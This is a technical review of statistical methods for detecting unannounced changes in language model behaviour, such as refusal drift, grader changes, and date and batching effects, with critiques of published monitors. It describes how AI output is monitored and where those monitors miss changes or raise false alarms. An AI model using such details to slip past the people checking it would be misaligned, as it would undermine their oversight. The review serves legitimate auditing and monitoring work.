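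For one planned look with 34 flips on each of ten panels, the boosting factor is about 5.9. It raises an e-value of 3.7 to about 22, so if all ten panels had flips split 24 to 10, boosted e-BH would flag all ten. This matches the result from BH without any assumption about dependence between panels. The factor is valid only for that planned look, because the distribution of an e-process at an arbitrary stopping time is unknown.

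Boosting factors can be larger when it is safe to assume positive dependence. *Improved thresholds for e-values* (2024) derives factors with and without that assumption, but warns that useful ones may be hard to obtain from other kinds of partial information.

*Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025) improves e-BH without requiring the team to know any distribution. For every possible set of unchanged panels, its closed e-BH procedure calculates the share of proposed flags that would be false if exactly those panels were unchanged. The team can raise the flags if, for every set, the average e-value in the set is at least that share divided by α. One of these sets contains exactly the panels that really are unchanged, and its average e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most α.

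In the ten-panel example, closed e-BH also flags the fourth panel, whose e-value is 30. The hardest condition to meet is for the set containing that panel and the five with the lowest e-values. If those six panels were unchanged, one of the four flags would be false, so their average e-value must be at least 0.25/0.05 = 5. Their average is 5.9, so the condition is met. A fifth flag would fail this check because the next panel's e-value, 8, is too low.

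Closed e-BH flags everything that e-BH does and sometimes more, so there is little reason not to use it if the software is available. The paper also shows that the team can, in a specific sense, choose α after seeing the data. But Tavyrikov and colleagues' counterexample also applies to closed e-BH, so using the highest e-values so far is still unsafe.

*Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) originally left open whether the same idea could improve the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure for p-values. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (2026) shows that it can. The improved procedure, closed BH, never flags fewer panels than BH. It is valid under PRDS, but not guaranteed to be valid under arbitrary dependence.

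### Monitors that run indefinitely

An ordinary e-process is slow to detect a change that comes after many months without one, so a long-running monitor would use an e-detector for each panel. If each of ten e-detectors has an average run length of ten years, the team can expect roughly one false alarm a year in total.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that such a monitor can't also control the FDR at every stopping time. With a finite average run length, the monitor will eventually raise an alarm even if no model ever changes. If a team stops at that first alarm and reports it, the report contains only false alarms, so the FDR at that time is 100%. A longer average run length delays the report but doesn't lower the FDR.

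The opposite choice is to keep the FDR below α for every possible set of change dates, however long the monitor runs. Halme and Koivunen explain that if nothing changes, the chance of ever raising an alarm must then be at most α. Existing methods achieve this with thresholds that rise over time, so they are slow to detect late changes.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise called error over patience, which is the FDR divided by the expected monitoring time. Their procedure, e-d-BH, applies the e-BH rule to e-detectors. To keep the FDR at or below 5% in any report within a year of weekly looks, the monitoring team sets α to 0.05/52. With ten panels, the kth-largest e-detector value is then compared with 10,400/k. The guarantee covers a report made at the first alarm, but the limit on the FDR grows with time and reaches 10% after two years.

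The previous section used a threshold of 520 for a single panel. At the growth rate in that example, a lone drifting panel would take about 2.6 weeks longer to reach 10,400 than to reach 520. If three panels drifted equally, each would need to reach only 3,467, which would take about 1.7 weeks longer than reaching 520.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested the procedure on 100 independent simulated streams, some of which shifted by half a standard deviation at time 101. Each delay in the table is the average number of observations a method needed after the change to flag 80% of the changed streams.

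| Method | Chance of an alarm by time 400 if nothing changes | Delay, 10 streams change | Delay, 50 streams change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts, no correction for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Bonferroni with e-detectors | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |
| e-BH on e-detectors divided by elapsed time | 5.9% | 77 | 68 |

The last method controls the FDR at any date fixed in advance, but its guarantee doesn't cover a report made at the first alarm. An older method, which applies BH to CUSUM charts, has the same kind of guarantee with a target of 5%. When nothing had changed and the team reported at the first alarm, that method gave a false report in 91% of runs.

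Another approach is to assume a probability distribution for the date of each change. Halme and Koivunen note that a single common threshold then controls the FDR, averaged over that distribution. A wrong assumption can lead to false alarms. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested one such method, which assumed that each stream had a 50% chance of changing at some point. In runs where none of the 100 streams changed, its first report was false 95% of the time. A team monitoring somebody else's model seldom has good grounds for choosing such a distribution.

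### Searching for behaviours that nobody listed

The methods so far need a list of panels. A team might instead ask a language model to look for new patterns in another model's behaviour, and such a search can test many hypotheses. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem at Google DeepMind. One of its five tasks was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English.

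The first search methods tested relied on a language model's own judgement of what it had found. There was no list of correct answers, so each claimed finding was retested with 100 new queries to estimate the false discovery rate (FDR). Depending on the method, between 40% and nearly all of the reported behaviours were false.

They then used half the queries for the search and the other half for fresh tests of its findings. They converted the resulting p-values to e-values and applied boosted e-BH with a target FDR of 10%. The estimated FDR fell to around the target on average, though it was higher on some tasks. The number of true discoveries fell by an average of 36%.

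Some of this loss may arise because the maximum number of hypotheses for e-BH must be set before the search begins. In the ten-panel example, if the team had left room for 20 panels and used only ten, the required e-value at rank k would have been 400/k, and e-BH would have flagged nothing.

Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. To keep its guarantee, it stops testing a hypothesis once the e-value reaches 50 or after three rounds. In the standard form, the program that chooses what to test next receives only rough ranges of e-values and none of the model's outputs. DISCO made more true discoveries than the comparable methods with the same target. Its guarantee depends on no false hypothesis reaching an e-value of 50, a condition that Madras and colleagues expect to hold in about 97% of runs.

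The experiments looked for patterns in one version of a model and didn't compare two dates. Using the approach for drift is therefore an extrapolation, but separating search from testing should work there too. If a team notices a suspicious group of flips in old snapshots, it should test that group on new responses.

### The cost when only one panel drifts

e-BH has no advantage over Bonferroni when a single panel changes, because the required value at rank 1 is K/α for both. The table shows how much evidence a drifting panel needs if 70% of its flips go towards refusal, the bettor always puts 70% of her money on refusal, and all drifting panels gain evidence at the same rate.

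| Panels watched | Panels that drift | Required e-value | Average flips needed per drifting panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 36 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 36 |
| 10 | 3 | 66.7 | 51 |
| 10 | 1 | 200 | 64 |
| 60 | 1 | 1,200 | 86 |

The added detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of panels. At 16 flips a week, watching ten panels instead of one delays the detection of a change in a single panel by nearly two weeks, and watching 60 delays it by about three weeks.

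A team can reduce this delay for the panels it cares about most by multiplying their e-values by larger weights. *False discovery rate control with e-values* shows that e-BH keeps its guarantee if the team chooses the weights in advance and they average no more than 1. Suppose the panel on drug dosages gets a weight of 5.5 and the other nine get 0.5. If the dosage panel alone drifts, it needs an e-value of 36 instead of 200, or about 44 flips instead of 64. Any other panel that drifts alone needs an e-value of 400, or about 73 flips.

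## When an alarm sounds, has the model changed or the measurement?

A valid alarm shows that the recorded labels have changed by more than chance would explain, but the model is only one of the things that produce those labels. The software that sends a prompt may add today's date, the server groups requests into batches, and a grader decides whether each reply counts as a refusal. A change in any of these can alter the labels. The false-alarm guarantees don't cover such cases, because the pattern of labels has really changed.

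When a team scores live requests, an alarm may also sound because users have started asking about different things. A fixed panel rules this out, although heavier traffic can still affect its results by making the batches larger.

### How a changed grader imitates drift

The grader may be a list of phrases such as "I cannot", a small classifier, or another language model. If it is a language model behind an API, its provider can also update it without notice.

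Suppose the model actually refuses 120 of the 400 prompts in the running example and answers the other 280, and its behaviour never changes. The old grader recognises 95% of the refusals (114) and mislabels 2% of the answers as refusals (about 6), so it records 120 refusals. An update makes the grader mislabel 7% of the answers (about 20), and the recorded total rises to 134. These are the same two totals as in the first invented panel, but here the change in the grader caused the whole increase.

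If the replies are identical and the new grader repeats the old one's mistakes, all 14 flips go towards refusal. The exact McNemar test then gives p = 0.0001, and the directional e-process reaches about 1,090. Adding ten ordinary flips in each direction makes the split 24 to 10, as in the running example.

A change in the grader can also hide drift. If the model's true refusals rise from 120 to 134 while the share that the grader detects falls from 95% to 85%, the recorded total stays at about 114.

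These error rates are realistic. For *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 replies that a small language model had labelled as refusals, and found that 27.2% contained a substantive answer. In the example, the figure for the new grader is only 15% (20 of 134).

The effect of changing graders depends on what they have to judge. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, had two language models grade the same 2,376 replies from a Gemini model. One grader found usable harmful content in 6.4% of them and the other in 17.4%. A team that switched from the first grader to the second between snapshots would have seen 266 flips towards harm and 5 away from it on these replies.

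On refusals, the same two graders disagreed 25 times in one direction and 24 in the other. Switching from one grader to the other wouldn't set off a directional monitor, though it would add about 2 points of churn. In a later audit of 185 replies, the graders matched the human label 182 and 183 times on refusal, and 178 and 177 times on harmful content. Refusal seems safer to monitor than harmful content.

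### An anchor set for the grader

A team can check a grader by having it grade old replies again. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this check into a second monitor that runs alongside the main one.

Li's main monitor tracks how good a product's replies are. A cheap language model scores every reply, and a more expensive one, the judge, scores a sample of them. For each combination of topic and quality (such as helpfulness or correctness), a separate e-process tests whether the judge's average score has fallen by more than 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale. This monitor can't distinguish worse replies from a harsher judge.

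The anchor set is a fixed collection of items that people scored before monitoring began. In Li's main experiments it has 200 items. After every fifth live reply, the current judge scores one anchor drawn at random, and the monitor calculates the gap

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

which lies between 0 and 1. The baseline q₀ is the average gap over the whole anchor set for the original judge. A bettor who suspects that the judge has become harsher multiplies her money by 1 + λ(q₀ − g), and one who suspects that it has become more lenient multiplies hers by 1 + λ(g − q₀). This is the same kind of bet as in the churn monitor. With five qualities and two directions there are ten bettors, so for a 10% false-alarm rate the threshold for each is 10/0.10, or 100.

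The gap on the anchors depends only on the stored items, their human scores and the judge. The items and human scores are frozen, and the monitored product never processes the anchors, so only a change in the judge can shift the average gap. If only the product changes, the average gap stays at q₀ however bad the new replies get, and the anchor monitor has at most a 10% chance of ever raising an alarm.

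Li describes q₀ as exact because it covers every anchor. This is true if the judge always gives the same item the same score. If the judge's scores vary from call to call, scoring the anchors once gives only a noisy estimate, and treating it as exact can create a false trend, as a frozen January baseline does. Scoring each anchor several times at the start would reduce the problem.

The last part of the method is a rule for deciding whether the judge or the system has changed. A changed judge affects both monitors, but the main one may react first. Li therefore sets a guard window of W items after the main monitor's alarm. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the main one or during this window, the verdict is "judge". Otherwise, the verdict is "system". A wider window gives the anchor monitor more time to raise an alarm, but it also delays every "system" verdict.

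### How often the verdict was right

Li tested the method on 1,498 replies from AI assistants and 1,498 summaries of online posts. Each condition had 60 runs, and each run was a stream of 1,200 items with a change after the 300th.

The first test simulated a silent version change by replacing the judge, gemini-3.1-pro-preview, with gemini-3.5-flash. The new judge was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.072 on average for any quality. On the assistant replies, the verdict was "judge" in all 60 runs, typically about 500 items after the change, by which time the judge had scored about 100 anchors. On the summaries, the verdict was "judge" in 50 of 60 runs, and the other ten had no alarm.

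The system was not blamed in any run, but this was an easy case because the main monitor checks only for falling scores, so a more lenient judge can't trigger it.

The harder test gave the same judge a stricter scoring prompt, which lowered most scores and did set off the main monitor. Half of the 120 runs on each dataset also contained a real drop in quality. The table shows how many runs ended with the verdict "judge", which Li counts as correct whether or not quality fell.

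| Guard window | Assistant replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 items | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The strict prompt lowered scores further on the summaries, so the anchors reacted sooner. (Li's abstract gives the last result as 240 of 240, but the table of results contains only 120 such runs.)

The method depends on having enough anchors. With 50 anchors, one scored after every 20 live replies, and a guard window of 50, the method wrongly returned the verdict "system" after an artificial drop in the judge's scores in 48 of 60 runs on the assistant replies and 58 of 60 on the summaries. The main monitor collected evidence from the changed judge much faster than the anchor monitor did.

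Li also ran two older methods on the same anchor scores. One was a z-test on a rolling window, repeated at the 5% level after every new score, which Li describes as standard industry practice. The other was the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM chart, with a threshold calibrated on 60 streams in which nothing changed. These are the results for the assistant replies:

| Method | False alarms with no change | Version change detected | Strict prompt detected |
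|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor e-processes | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% |

The z-test's false-alarm rate is what one would expect from so many looks. In 16 of the 60 runs with a change, it raised an alarm before the change. Page–Hinkley raised an alarm no more often for the subtle version change than for no change, although it detected 40% of such changes on the summaries.

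The e-processes detected 97% of the changes here, compared with the 60 of 60 reported earlier, probably because this comparison excludes alarms raised before the change. If so, two of the 60 earlier detections were false alarms that happened to give the right verdict.

The whole system cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every reply, rising to about 70% with the widest guard window. The anchors account for 20 of those percentage points.

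### What the anchors cannot settle

A "judge" verdict doesn't rule out a drop in the product's quality. Of the 110 correct verdicts on the assistant replies, 53 came from runs in which quality had also fallen. Li's rule deliberately doesn't try to separate the two cases, because a changed judge invalidates the main monitor's evidence. The team has to re-score recent replies with a judge it trusts before it can say anything about the product.

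A "system" verdict also covers many possible causes. Li's main monitor scores live replies, so harder questions from users could lower the average score without any change in the model. The verdict would also be "system" if the cause were a new date in the system prompt or a different batch size.

The anchors can also go out of date. If the team's idea of a good answer changes, the old human scores no longer reflect it, and people have to label the anchors again. Because Li pools the anchors across topics, a change in the judge that affects only coding questions takes longer to detect.

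An unchanged grader can also make new mistakes because the replies look different. Zahran and colleagues found that a standard list of refusal phrases missed every refusal by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, because the model writes curly apostrophes and the list used straight ones. If an update switched a model from straight to curly apostrophes, a keyword grader would record a sharp drop in refusals. The anchors' grades would not change, since their text still has straight apostrophes.

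*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a more extreme case from experiments that altered a model's internal activity with increasing strength and used a keyword list to count refusals. At the two highest strengths, where the replies broke down into repetition, the list agreed with an independent judge on only 60% and 50% of replies.

Language-model graders are vulnerable too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models, mostly under attacks designed to make them misbehave. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the model that wrote the reply. These replies were unusually hard to judge because people labelled only those that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful. Replies to an ordinary refusal panel should be much easier to grade. Even so, a grader that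 worked well on a model's old replies may do worse on its new ones, and checking this requires human labels on the new replies.

### The date in the system prompt

Zahran and colleagues found that moving the system prompt's date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of answers between right and wrong, about as many as a change of batch size did (4.2%). The figure for the date change ranged from 1.0% to 22.9% across combinations of model and benchmark.

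For the two Llama models, the output depended mostly on the month, and for Mistral and gpt-oss mostly on the year, so the effect isn't always steady day-to-day variation. A panel could therefore show a sudden shift in January that looks just like a model update.

The date seems to affect which prompts a model refuses more than its overall refusal rate. Zahran and colleagues gave the models 100 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 100 unsafe prompts. No date between 2024 and 2026 significantly changed any model's refusal rate on the safe prompts. The table shows the share of all 200 prompts whose outcome changed, counting a reply that never reached a final answer as a separate outcome.

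| Model | Between two dates | Same date, requests batched in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Mistral-24B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 14.0% | 9.0% |

A noise floor measured on a single day would be five times too low for a churn monitor on Llama-3.2-3B. A directional monitor would probably be unaffected.

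That may not hold if the team chose its prompts by their outcome on a particular day. Zahran and colleagues reran 786 attack prompts that had all succeeded against Llama-3.2-3B on one date. On other dates between 2024 and 2026, 15% to 32% of them failed. Since every prompt started as a success, all the flips were from success to failure. A panel of only prompts that the model refused on the day of selection would similarly flip in one direction, from refusing to answering.

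The remedy is to keep the date in the system prompt constant and record it with every snapshot. None of the eleven evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues examined keeps it constant by default.

### Batching and numerical noise

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, reports a local test of three small models in which batching initially appeared to change 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of capability labels. Manual review, done by only one person, cut the safety figure to about 0.16%. The reviewer judged 17 of 63 apparent changes genuine. Most of the rest were scoring errors, such as the scorer failing to recognise a refusal once its wording changed, so the gap between safety and capability may have come largely from the scorer.

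A follow-up with 15 models did not find that safety labels were generally less stable than capability labels. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often, and the rate for individual models ranged from zero to 2.39%. Models whose text changed more under batching also tended to have more changes in their safety labels (a correlation of 0.91). The type of safety training made no detectable difference.

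Across the 15 models, 159 of these flips went towards refusal and 81 away from it. That split would be highly significant under McNemar's test if the flips were independent, but they probably weren't, because the same prompts appeared at several batch sizes. The split still shows that batching noise can favour one direction. The null hypothesis that flips are equally likely in both directions requires the same conditions on both dates, and a new batch size changes those conditions. If a provider changes its batching, a directional monitor can therefore raise an alarm about a model whose weights haven't changed.

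Another follow-up tested whether the other requests in a batch affect a model's answers, and found no overall effect. The test could detect only effects of about 4.7 percentage points or more, and batch sharing was confirmed in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 flips in a clear direction, 28 were towards unsafe answers. These flips are too few to settle the question, but enough to justify a larger test.

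To examine the mechanism, the last experiment reran 55 cases in which a label had seemed to change, using vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Under the standard settings, 22 labels flipped. With an option that makes the arithmetic independent of batch size, no labels flipped and no text changed. This option is available to teams that run their own models but not to customers of a closed API.

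### Checks to run after an alarm

The checks that need no new calls to the monitored model come first, but they require the team to have kept the full text of every reply, not just its label.

| Check, in order | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Compare the logs of the two snapshots | Changes in the team's own prompts, settings and software |
| Grade the stored replies from both snapshots again, with one grader | A changed grader |
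| Have people read the replies that flipped | Grading errors caused by a new style of reply |
| Send the panel again at several different times | A temporary server fault |
| Restore the old date, batch size and software one at a time | Whichever of these the team restored |
| Send the panel to an unchanged reference model | A cause that affects every model the team tests |

The logs should include the exact prompt after the software has filled in the date, along with the versions of the grader and all libraries, because even small upgrades can change the results. In a pilot by Zahran and colleagues, upgrading a common library while keeping the same model and prompts changed 10 of 32 replies and the labels of two of those.

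Grading both snapshots again works even if the old grader no longer exists, because the comparison only needs one grader to label both. In the example of the changed grader, the new one would also find 134 refusals in the first snapshot, leaving ten flips in each direction and no sign of drift. Results from Zhou, Yao and colleagues give this approach some support. The switch of graders that almost tripled the measured rate of harmful content barely changed the difference between two kinds of prompt, which fell from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points.

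This comparison can't show which grader is right, so the team should also run the current grader on an anchor set of stored replies with human labels. If 200 anchors have the same mix as the panel, the change from 2% to 7% would flip about seven labels, all towards refusal (exact p = 0.016). With 100 anchors, it would flip three or four, too few for the test to detect the change.

The people who read the flipped replies shouldn't know which snapshot each one came from. With 34 flips there are only 68 replies to read. The team should also include replies to some prompts that didn't flip, because a grader can miss real changes.

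New calls to the model then show whether the change persists. They also give a less biased estimate of its size than the snapshots that set off the alarm. If the labels return to normal within a day, the most likely explanation is a temporary fault, though the provider may also have reversed an update.

A team that runs its own model can easily restore the old date and batch size. A team that uses an API can set any date that its own software adds, but not one that the provider adds, and it can't choose the batch size. Comparing calls made at busy and quiet hours is a rough substitute, since batches probably grow with load.

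A reference model helps distinguish a change in the model from a change in the measurement if it goes through the same software and grader. If its labels also changed, the cause is probably something the two models share. If they didn't, the change is probably specific to the monitored model, though the same pattern would appear if the grader were reacting to that model's new style.

If none of these checks explains the alarm, the remaining causes are on the provider's side: new weights, a new safety filter, a hidden prompt, different routing or different batching. The customer usually can't tell which of these is responsible. When Zhou, Yao and colleagues called Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model in October 2026, neither provider reported which version had answered.

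## What have monitors found on real language models?

Monitors have found many signs that models change while their names stay the same. Providers have confirmed almost none of these alarms, and few come with a proven limit on false alarms. Some monitors measure a chosen behaviour, such as refusals or toxic language. Others look for any change in output, which is often cheaper and more sensitive but gives less information about whether the change affects users.

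### Betting on toxicity scores

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied an early betting test to language models. The test sends each prompt to a trusted baseline model and to the current model, and a scoring program rates both replies from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, turns each score into a number between −q and q, where q is less than one half. If the baseline's reply scores b and the current model's reply scores b′, the bettor multiplies her money by

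(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

where ε is the tolerance, the largest difference between the two models that the team is willing to accept.

With a tolerance of zero, the null hypothesis is that the two models have the same distribution of scores. φ(b) and φ(b′) then have the same average, so the factor averages 1. With a positive tolerance, the null hypothesis is that no permitted network can separate the two averages by more than ε. The numerator then averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds exp(ε), so the factor still averages at most 1. Ville's inequality therefore limits the lifetime false-alarm probability to 5% if the team raises an alarm at 20.

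The tolerance reduces the bettor's money at every prompt. At ε = 0.0038, the smallest positive value in the experiments, this reduction alone divides the money by about 4 million over 4,000 prompts. Only a difference larger than the tolerance can be expected to offset this loss.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered versions of each. With zero tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts for versions that differed more from the original. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. But they repeated this comparison only 24 times, so at most one run raised an alarm, and one alarm in 24 runs can't rule out a true rate as high as 18%. The proof is therefore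 much stronger evidence of false-alarm control than this experiment.

The researchers then trained five versions of Llama 3, each on a different group of unrelated tasks, and measured whether their replies had become more toxic. At low tolerances, the test flagged all five versions in every run. The most toxic version had been trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

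In two settings the tolerance exceeded the estimated true difference, but 3 of 24 runs in each still raised an alarm. The paper gives the probability of this as at most 8.6%, but that is the chance of exactly three false alarms at a 5% rate. The chance of three or more is about 12%, so neither result is surprising.

The team also set the tolerance to the difference that adding worked examples to the prompt made to Llama 3's translations, so that the test would ignore this harmless variation. Aya-23-8B, a much better translation model, still set off the alarm in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts.

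Comparing fresh replies from both models avoids relying on a frozen baseline, but a customer monitoring for silent drift usually can't keep the old model available. The test can also miss a backdoor, which changes behaviour only when a rare trigger appears in the prompt. All the experiments used open models that the team could alter, so they don't show how often commercial services change.

### Refusals on social issues

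The study of refusals on live services closest to the panels in the earlier examples is AI Watchman, which Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia texts on these 421 topics and translated them into Chinese. Because the texts come from an encyclopedia, a refusal is more likely to be a response to the subject than to insults or false claims.

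On a biweekly schedule, the system asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat each text and records whether they refuse. It also sends the texts to OpenAI's moderation service, which flags unwanted content. A public website charts the rates for 52 topic categories. This gives a much more detailed record than two audits a year apart, such as Facchini's.

Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across models. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, in line with OpenAI's description of GPT-5. Scores on tests of truthfulness, bias and toxicity also tend to shift between successive releases of open models, so a score from one release may not hold for the next.

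Unannounced changes are more relevant to monitoring. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing text about Israel substantially more often. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who send abortion drugs by post. Dai and colleagues suggest possible links to political events but present such findings as starting points for further investigation.

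That caution seems right, because the charts offer many chances for a striking change to appear. Each round has 260 series to inspect, one for each of 52 categories on five services, counting DeepSeek's two languages separately. If a reader applied the exact McNemar test with Bonferroni's correction to all 260 series in a single round, a category would need at least 14 flips to raise an alarm, even if they all went in the same direction. The average category has 60 texts, of which a typical model refuses one or two, so small policy changes on one topic would be hard to distinguish from noise.

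### The probabilities of one token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each new token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the reply. These log probabilities can reveal a change in the model even when the chosen token stays the same.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a monitor that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. It averages each token's log probability over one set of requests made before a possible change and another made after it. Its statistic, S, is the absolute difference between each token's two averages, averaged across tokens.

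In laboratory tests, a permutation test gave the p-value for S. The test pools the results from both periods and splits them at random many times. The p-value is the share of these splits in which S is at least as large as in the real data.

On altered versions of five small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning and could reliably detect the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights. A test based on algebra questions needed about 6% of the weights to be removed, and one that compared longer replies needed half. An hourly request would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the longer replies.

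The team then monitored 189 endpoints (each one model served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. They had no record of when the models had changed, so they set a strict threshold instead of using the permutation test. Every hour, the monitor compared the latest 24 results with the previous 24. It flagged a change if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

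This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, had nine changes flagged on 14 endpoints. OpenAI had none on 19 endpoints, although the average rate would have produced about six. OpenAI's models may have been more stable, or their log probabilities may have been noisier, which would have made the threshold harder to reach.

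The threshold of twelve standard deviations rests on judgement rather than proof. Exceeding it would be overwhelming evidence if S followed a normal distribution, but nothing guarantees that it does. For an arbitrary distribution, the chance of exceeding the mean by that much can be as high as 1 in 145 at each look. The team made about 375,000 hourly comparisons, so in the worst case the rule could have produced about 2,600 false alarms. The true number is probably far smaller, especially since S also had to exceed 1.0.

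The live monitor is also much less sensitive than the laboratory test because it requires S to exceed 1.0, which means that token probabilities must change by a factor of about 2.7 on a typical token. It compares one day with the next, so it could miss a change that a provider introduces gradually over several weeks. The 37 alarms may therefore leave out many smaller changes.

Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also make the method more expensive, as OpenAI did on 24 September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter.

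### Prompts with two tied answers

Most of the same team then developed B3IT, a method that needs only the model's reply (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely reply, because a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

The effect is strongest at a low temperature, where word choice is least random. If the scores of the two leading tokens differ by d, the model chooses the higher-scoring one with probability

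1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

at temperature T. With an exact tie, this is 50%. Suppose an update raises d from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises only to 50.2%, but at a temperature of 0.001 it rises to 99.995%. For a prompt with one clear favourite, lowering the temperature has the opposite effect, because the model keeps choosing that token before and after a small update.

To choose prompts, B3IT sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that receive more than one distinct reply. It then collects 50 new replies to each chosen prompt as a baseline, because the three that led to the prompt's selection were unusually varied. Rounding and server noise produce exact ties in practice, although in theory they should almost never occur. B3IT therefore depends partly on the same noise that a churn monitor has to subtract, and a change in server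 load could alter its results.

The paper proves error limits for a simple test that raises an alarm if any token appears only before or only after the possible change. These limits apply to a single comparison and depend heavily on the number of replies. If two tokens remain equally likely, three new replies will all be the same 25% of the time, so a test with one prompt and three replies would have a false-alarm rate of about 25%.

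The live monitor used a stricter rule. It sent up to five prompts three times a day and measured how far the replies had moved from the baseline, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for an equal period. If all five prompts were exact ties, each would give three matching replies on the same day only about 0.1% of the time, so four such days in a row would be very unlikely. A four-day server problem could still satisfy the rule, and the monitor needed at least four days to count a real change.

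The second study found eight changes on 53 endpoints over 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. That is almost three times the rate in the earlier study, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the second study was short and used mostly cheap endpoints.

At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring with B3IT would cost about $2.20 a year. This is more than log probability tracking costs, but B3IT works on many more services. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found at least one suitable prompt on 73% to 78% of them, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they let the model reason first. A prompt that is tied for one model is seldom tied for another, so a monitoring team may need to search again each time the model changes.

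### Fingerprints from 800 requests

Stability Monitor uses the same prompts for every model, so it doesn't have to search for model-specific ones. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. Every few hours, it sends an endpoint 800 short requests, repeating each prompt several times. It turns the first token of each reply into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The full set of vectors is the endpoint's fingerprint.

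To compare a baseline fingerprint with a new one, the monitor calculates an energy distance for each prompt. If X and X′ are two baseline replies and Y and Y′ are two new ones, the distance is

2 × average(|X − Y|) − average(|X − X′|) − average(|Y − Y′|)

The formula subtracts the ordinary variation in both periods, as excess churn does. For refusals scored 0 or 1, it equals twice the excess churn. The monitor sums the distances over all prompts and uses a permutation test to get a p-value. It then combines the p-values over time using methods based on e-values. When the combined evidence passes a threshold, the monitor records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

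Leshin and colleagues give neither the threshold nor the exact rule for combining the p-values. These details matter because every p-value uses the same baseline until the next alarm, and using e-values doesn't remove that problem. Suppose the first fingerprint happened to be unusual and later comparisons kept giving p-values of about 0.1. If the monitor converted each p-value to an e-value with the calibrator 1/(2√p) and multiplied the results, the product would pass 20 after seven comparisons, even though the model hadn't changed.

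In an encouraging laboratory test, the monitor detected all five changes that the team made to a model on its own server: a different model family, a newer version, different serving software, lower-precision weights and a lower temperature. Four of them triggered an alarm at the next fingerprint, while the reduction in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, needed 18 fingerprints. There were no false alarms, but the monitor took only a few fingerprints before each change, so the experiment provides little evidence about the false-alarm rate over months.

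The monitor compared live services hosting the same open model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, it detected no changes at the endpoint run by Moonshot, which made the model. At another host, DeepInfra, nearly every fingerprint set off an alarm. Constant variation in DeepInfra's servers seems a more plausible explanation than a model update every few hours. A typical fingerprint takes less than ten minutes, so a temporary server condition could affect all 800 replies at once. The permutation test would then greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

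### Guarantees and confirmed changes

The five monitors differ greatly in cost and in how they limit false alarms.

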